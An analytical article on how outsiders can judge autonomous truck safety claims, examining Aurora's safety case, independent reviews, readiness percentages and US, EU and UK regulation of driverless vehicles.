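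### The observer in the cab

The truck maker can also have a say in the decision. Paccar, the parent company of Peterbilt and Kenworth, built Aurora's first driverless trucks. Within weeks of the launch, Paccar asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, explained at the time that Paccar's truck had some prototype parts. Aurora agreed to the request but maintained that its system still did all the driving and did not need the observer.

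In the autumn of 2025, Aurora celebrated 100,000 driverless miles, but Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) still treated freight without a driver in the cab as a future launch. Aurora's usage fits the definition of driverless as long as the observer in the cab neither drives nor supervises. Those miles are as informative as miles with an empty cab if the observer would never have touched the controls, even in an emergency, but if the observer might have braked, the record may leave out failures that a human prevented.

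The newer trucks run without an observer because Aurora bought the International tractors itself and no partner asked for one. Aurora hired the engineering company Roush to fit them with its equipment. Paccar hasn't changed its position, and its chief executive said in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks. Aurora plans to phase out its Peterbilts by the end of the year.

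So the empty cab reflects a change of truck as well as any improvement in the software. If Paccar's concern was about prototype parts, Aurora also has to show that the new tractor's brakes, steering and power supply can cope with a fault when nobody is on board. It can't establish this from hundreds of thousands of miles in Peterbilts and needs evidence about the International truck.

### Are interstates similar enough for skills to transfer?

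Aurora argues that it can expand quickly because of the "self-similarity of the U.S. interstate highway system". It divides the work of opening a route into teaching driving skills and mapping the road. In February 2026, it considered that it already had the skills needed for the southern United States. Software can now build much of a new map after a single manual drive, with little or no human help.

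There are good reasons to expect driving skills to transfer between interstate routes. Interstates have controlled access, and federal standards make their lanes, signs and ramps broadly alike. A car that cuts in near Waco moves much like one that cuts in near Houston, so the truck's driving software doesn't need retraining to brake for it. If no skills transferred, developers could not afford a national network.

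The quick opening of Laredo, which Aurora presents as confirmation, mostly shows how soon the company was satisfied. A developer that assumes two roads are alike will run fewer new tests and finish sooner, whether or not they are. Six weeks also yields little direct evidence about rare events. If ten trucks had each driven 400 miles of the new route every day, they would have covered 168,000 miles and met a scenario class that occurs ten times per million miles about twice. The case that the trucks can handle rare scenarios on that route therefore has to rest almost entirely on evidence from elsewhere.

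Similar roads can also have different weather and traffic. The El Paso route required work on dust storms that the Houston route had not, and the return trip could not start until it had been validated separately.

A better test would be to predict the results for each scenario class before opening a route, then compare them with supervised driving. Suppose the truck brakes too hard in 2% of merges on existing routes. Engineers should then expect about 10 hard-braking cases in 500 merges on the new route. A count of 8 or 12 would fit the claim that the skill transfers. A count of 20 would be strong evidence against it, since a truck with the same 2% rate would reach 20 or more by chance less than 1% of the time. Steady results across many classes, in both directions and in different weather, would support Aurora's argument much better than a short validation or a clean collision record.

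The argument would be weaker if one scenario class got clearly worse, even if the average held steady. It would also be weaker if the new route kept producing events that fit no existing class, or if failures traced back to something local, such as how a state's road crews lay out lane closures. Aurora has not published results by scenario class for its old and new routes, so the argument remains plausible but largely untested in public.

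### Waymo's move onto freeways

Waymo's robotaxis show how an expansion can go wrong in a single class of scenario. The company had long experience on city streets when it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). It resumed freeway rides in late July 2026, after the pause and recall over freeway work zones.

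On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state on November 11. The department noted that the new incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions after similar incidents in May.

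The department's objection concerned workers and equipment in active work zones. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the US 101 incidents, and its service was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, but neither fact resolves that objection. Waymo must show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before they can use California freeways without a driver again. Waymo told CBS News that it would meanwhile continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

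This case bears on Aurora's argument because weaknesses can transfer between similar roads as easily as skills can. The earlier recall followed failures in both Arizona and California. After the ban, Waymo also restricted freeway trips in its other markets. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* lists places where it had expanded onto freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If Aurora's trucks have a weakness at a certain kind of lane closure, they could repeat it on similar highways from Houston to Phoenix.

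## How outsiders can check the claim

When Aurora adds rain or a new route to its domain, its executives decide whether the evidence is good enough. A carrier that buys the truck, an insurer that covers it and a regulator responsible for the highway have to judge for themselves with much less of that evidence. The safety case is the best place to start because it is meant to connect a broad claim, such as "safe throughout the domain", to particular test results.

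### One branch of Aurora's safety case

Aurora's safety case starts from one claim, that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this claim into five principles. The vehicle must be safe when everything works, when something fails, and when people misuse it or an unavoidable event occurs. The company must also keep fixing the problems it finds and be trustworthy. Aurora splits each principle into narrower claims until a team can support each claim with evidence.

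Aurora published the upper levels of this framework in 2021. 电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), a repost on a Chinese electronics site, lists the claims in English. The branch about what the truck can detect runs as follows:

| Claim | What Aurora asserts |
|---|---|
| Top | The vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads |
| G1 | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation |
| G1.2 | It performs acceptably in the defined domain |
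| G1.2.3 | Its subsystems perform acceptably in that domain |
| G1.2.3.1 | Perception performs acceptably in that domain |
| G1.2.3.1.3 | How well the truck perceives its surroundings is "suitable for the ODD" |

The published branch ends there, and nobody can test "suitable" without a number. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a truck at 65 mph needs 183 meters to stop on a wet, level road. A testable claim one level down might therefore be that the truck detects an unlit person at least 183 meters away in 999 of 1,000 encounters at night and in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h. By the rule of three, about 3,000 test encounters without a late detection would support it. The developer would need similar claims for a tire in the lane, a stalled car and every other object the truck must stop for.

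One claim in Aurora's framework requires an analysis that justifies the thresholds and margins in every safety requirement. Another requires that potentially harmful events occur less often than "target metric(s)". The published wording allows either one target for the whole domain or a separate target for each scenario class. A truck could meet a single target and still do badly in rain at night. Separate targets would bring the claim close to requiring constant performance.

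Aurora deliberately left the wording of its claims open. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) explains that the framework sets out what the argument must achieve and lets engineering teams decide how. This keeps the claims valid when a standard or the technology changes, which is useful for a company that widens its domain every few months. But an outsider can't tell from a word like "suitable" how strict Aurora's requirement is.

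An industry guide that Aurora helped write concentrates on the lowest-level claims, the ones an outsider would most like to read. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* describes these claims as "detailed, testable statements that must be backed by hard evidence".

Outsiders can check the claim using two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results, while process evidence shows that engineers produced those results systematically. A reviewer needs both, because three thousand successful detections prove little if someone discarded the failures, and a flawless test procedure doesn't show that the truck can detect a person in the rain.

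### What the public can see

Aurora has published the upper claims of its safety case and the number of claims it contains. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 claims for driving with an operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. In 2024, Beuse gave a total of 460, of which 239 concerned normal driving and 45 concerned faults.

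The public can also read the 2025 summary of the domain, descriptions of Aurora's test methods, and the conclusions of an outside audit. In June 2024, Aurora commissioned TÜV SÜD to examine its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle risks. Over two months, the auditors read documents and interviewed the chief executive, safety leaders and randomly chosen employees. According to Aurora, they concluded that the company went beyond industry guidance. The audit is evidence about how the company is run, but it doesn't show how the truck drives.

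Aurora has not published the thresholds behind its claims, its results by scenario class or the risks its Safety Review Board has accepted. It tracks warning signs such as the rate of hard braking, but its 2025 report gives no values for them. Outsiders can therefore see that Aurora has asked sensible questions, but they have to trust the company about what it found.

### The Edge Case review

In June 2026, the safety consultancy Edge Case announced that it had spent three months reviewing Aurora's safety case. It found the case well structured, in line with industry best practices and actively maintained. The reviewers examined the structure of the whole case but checked only a sample of its claims, which they chose themselves. Their benchmarks were NHTSA's recommended safety elements and several industry standards, including UL 4600, which covers safety cases for autonomous products.

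Aurora hired Edge Case for this work, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. According to the announcement, Urmson has no role in selecting projects and does not review or influence reports. That addresses direct interference, but Edge Case still has a commercial reason to please developers, because its customers include Aurora and Torc, another US developer of self-driving trucks. A favorable finding would be more credible if an insurer or regulator had chosen the reviewer.

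According to Torc (2025), Edge Case assesses the company's safety case framework and the criteria for sufficient evidence before it assesses the completed evidence. Others could copy this order, which makes it harder to relax the criteria after seeing the results.

Reviewing the structure of a safety case can reveal a missing branch, such as the lack of any claim about pedestrians on the highway. Checking individual claims can show that the evidence exists, is up to date and supports what the developer says. These findings are useful because a developer can easily overlook a gap in an argument with hundreds of parts.

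A larger sample reveals more, but Edge Case's announcement does not give the sample size. If 5 of 500 claims rested on weak evidence and reviewers picked 50 at random, they would have a 59% chance of missing all five. They would need to check about 225 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers can improve these odds by focusing on the most dangerous claims, but then they learn less about the rest.

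A sound claim can also cover a scenario class in which the truck performs poorly, because the evidence for a single claim such as "suitable for the ODD" may span hundreds of classes. If the truck detects people in time in 99.9% of all tests but in only 60% of tests with someone lying in the lane on a wet night, a reviewer who looks only at the overall figure will miss the problem. Reviewers can establish performance in each class only by comparing its results with a pass criterion set in advance. Edge Case may have done this for some claims, but it announced no results by class.

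The finding also may not cover Aurora's second-generation trucks. Aurora retained Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 and launched those trucks in July. The announcement does not mention them, so a carrier that buys one should ask whether the review covered the evidence for that model.

### Readiness percentages

Some developers publish a percentage to show how close they are to driverless service. Beuse's slides gave an "Autonomy Readiness Measure" of 93% for Aurora's Dallas–Houston safety case in mid-January 2024, 15 months before the company's first driverless trips. In January 2025, Beuse wrote in *Aurora Informational Report* that the company was still closing its "few remaining claims".

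A percentage like this measures completed work. If each of the 460 claims had equal weight, 93% completion would leave about 32 unfinished. The last claims are probably among the hardest, since a team can finish a training manual long before it has enough test results on rare hazards. This may be why the final 7% took more than a year.

PlusAI reported 86% "Safety Case Readiness" for the first half of 2025, up from 75% in the previous half-year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Charts Roadmap to 2027 SuperDrive Launch* (2025). The company defines the measure as how mature and complete its safety case framework is, and wants it to reach 100% before its commercial launch in 2027. At 11 points per half-year, it would reach 100% in the first half of 2026, so PlusAI evidently expected the remaining work to go more slowly.

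None of these figures measures safety. A developer with 459 of 460 claims closed is 99.8% ready, but the open claim could concern a missing training record or the truck's ability to detect a person in its lane. The figure can also fall without the truck becoming less safe. If adding rain to the operational design domain reopens 46 of the 460 claims, readiness drops from 100% to 90%, although the truck drives on dry roads exactly as before. Even a figure of 100% means only that the company has accepted its own evidence for every claim.

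PlusAI also publishes two figures that describe driving. In the same half-year, its system drove 98% of the distance on specified routes without intervention, and 76% of trips needed no help from a remote operator or onboard driver. Both figures are averages, so they don't show whether the other 2% of the distance was scattered along the routes or was almost entirely in rain and road works.

### What US authorities require

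As of late 2026, no US federal safety standard specifies how well an automated driving system must drive. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the existing equipment standards, such as those for brakes and lights. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment covering 12 topics, including the operational design domain. Aurora's 2025 report is one example.

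NHTSA's standing order requires the companies it names to report crashes. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the order as an enforcement tool that helps the agency learn of crashes quickly, look for trends and open investigations. An amended version, which took effect in June 2025, drops some types of crash that rarely led to further action, though most remain reportable.

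Crash reports alone can't show how a truck performs in each scenario class. To calculate a crash rate in heavy rain, an analyst also needs the number of miles driven in heavy rain. Crash reports also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. In July 2026, NHTSA warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The warning was not specific to trucks, but a truck on an interstate will meet the same situations.

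Federal requirements may soon become more specific. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *America Leads* (2026), a national strategy released in September, describes the department's plans through fiscal year 2030 but creates no binding obligations (Fischer, 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*). The most relevant plan for freight is for FMCSA rules on operating, inspecting, repairing and maintaining automated trucks. *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026) reported that FMCSA was still developing its proposal. In late October, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) described the department as still working to update its regulations.

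NHTSA is also preparing minimum performance standards for automated driving systems. It has begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an arm of SAE International to gather data for them, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). The agency wants objective, repeatable tests that account for where a system would be the sole driver. If it follows through, the operational design domain would become part of a federal test for the first time. In June 2026, NHTSA dropped another proposed means of outside evaluation when it withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary program on safety, transparency and evaluation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

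NHTSA can already supervise some vehicles' domains as they grow. A manufacturer that wants to sell a vehicle without a brake pedal, for example, needs an exemption from the federal equipment standards. NHTSA can now attach an "operational authorization" to the exemption that limits how the vehicle may operate, and can revise it as the domain changes. This applies only to vehicles that need an exemption. Aurora says it fits its system to trucks that already meet the federal standards, so it can widen its domain without asking NHTSA for a new authorization.

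Congress could change this. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) describes a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, released in January, that would cover trucks and override state restrictions on them. The bill would replace NHTSA's standing order with a national crash database and require quarterly reports of total miles in commercial service. Those reports would make it possible to calculate an overall crash rate, but not a rate for each scenario class. In July, the transportation secretary was still asking Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing.

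For now, states decide on licensing, registration and traffic law. Before a company can deploy automated vehicles in California, it must state their operational design domain and show that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The state long barred automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its roads. In 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles drafted rules to admit them in stages, starting with a safety driver on board, and proposed 500,000 miles of testing before a truck could move up a stage. Even a crash-free record over that distance would be weak evidence, as it is for Aurora's 500,000 driverless miles. The department revised its draft after public comment, so a carrier planning a California route should check which rules are in force.

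### What Europe and the UN require

European authorities approve a type of vehicle before its manufacturer can sell it. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, covers journeys between fixed hubs, the kind most of Aurora's trucks make. The manufacturer has to define the domain and explain how the system recognizes the domain's limits. The approval authority then assesses the safety concept, audits the safety management system and tests the vehicle. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 650 million miles at 65 mph. This target applies to the operation as a whole, not to each scenario class.

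The UN's 2026 rules, which use the careful-driver benchmark, call for a safety case, an audit of the safety management system and monitoring once vehicles are in service. The rules come in two versions because some countries approve vehicles before sale while others, including the US, rely on manufacturers to certify them. Fischer notes that NHTSA helped shape the global technical regulation, the version for countries such as the US. The regulation won't bind a truck in Texas unless US regulators adopt it through their own rulemaking.

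Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 links permission to the domain most directly, because an authorization must specify the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. The Act also makes it an offense for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold information they need. However, much of the detail depends on later regulations. The government was still consulting on the safety principles in 2026 and aimed to have the full system in effect in the second half of 2027.

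A European or British regulator can demand evidence about the domain before service begins, while US federal regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong. Whether early approval includes a check of every scenario class depends on which results the regulator asks to see.

### The dispute over transparency

Truckers' and safety groups argue that developers publish too little for anyone else to judge them. When FMCSA asked for comments on the warning-beacon exemption, the Truck Safety Coalition objected to letting the technology into interstate commerce with "such a scarcity of information", Land Line reported. Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, accused the industry of fighting "even minimal transparency and accountability". The association, whose members compete with driverless trucks for freight but also share the road with them, has urged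 regulators not to rely on "unverified assurances from industry".

Developers reply that they already publish more than the law requires, and Aurora can point to its framework, its safety reports and two outside reviews. Beuse and Lieu argue that every developer should share its safety case openly, but they oppose a legal requirement because they think it would turn honest self-examination into "a check-the-box exercise". They also warn that thousands of pieces of evidence would mean little to readers without the argument that connects them, so they recommend publishing a report that summarizes the case instead.

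The worry about box-ticking is reasonable, because a company that expects a penalty for every gap in its safety case has a reason to write claims that are easy to satisfy. But this is an argument against prescribing the safety case, not against publishing results. A regulator could let the developer choose the form of the argument and still require a table with the exposure, pass criterion, number of tests and number of failures for each scenario class. The table would not overwhelm readers with raw evidence.

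Published results by class can be hard to compare because companies define classes differently. A company that divides rain into ten classes may appear to have a worse weak spot than one that puts all rain in a single class. A common list of classes would solve much of this problem. Developers may also fear that detailed results would help competitors or lead to alarming headlines. To address this, a company could give the full results to regulators and insurers in confidence and publish a shorter version. The critics are right on the central point, because Aurora's public record contains neither a table of results by class nor a statement that a regulator has seen one.

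### Questions to ask a developer

Carriers and insurers can ask for evidence before they sign a contract, without waiting for a new law. Charger Logistics, for example, has agreed to own and operate 500 trucks that use Aurora's system, with deliveries expected in 2027 and 2028. A customer of that size can make detailed results a condition of the purchase and compare them with logs from its own trucks.

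Every answer should name the truck model and software release, since results from one may not apply to another. A total such as "four million tests" doesn't answer any of these questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What limits are in force today? | A dated copy of the domain, with a number, unit and averaging period for each limit, the permitted loads and trailers, and whether a human must be on board |
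| How does the truck perform in each scenario class? | The exposure, pass criterion, number of tests and number of failures for each class, with simulated, track and road results shown separately |
| Which class is the worst? | The class with the least room to spare against its pass criterion, the uncertainty in that result, who bears the risk, and what the company is doing about it |
| How much time do trucks spend outside the domain? | A log of every exit, with its cause, its duration and where the truck stopped, checked against independent weather and road records |
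| Which claims did the last release reopen? | A list of those claims with the new evidence for each, the reasons for keeping any old evidence, and every risk the company accepted, with the fleet size it assumed |
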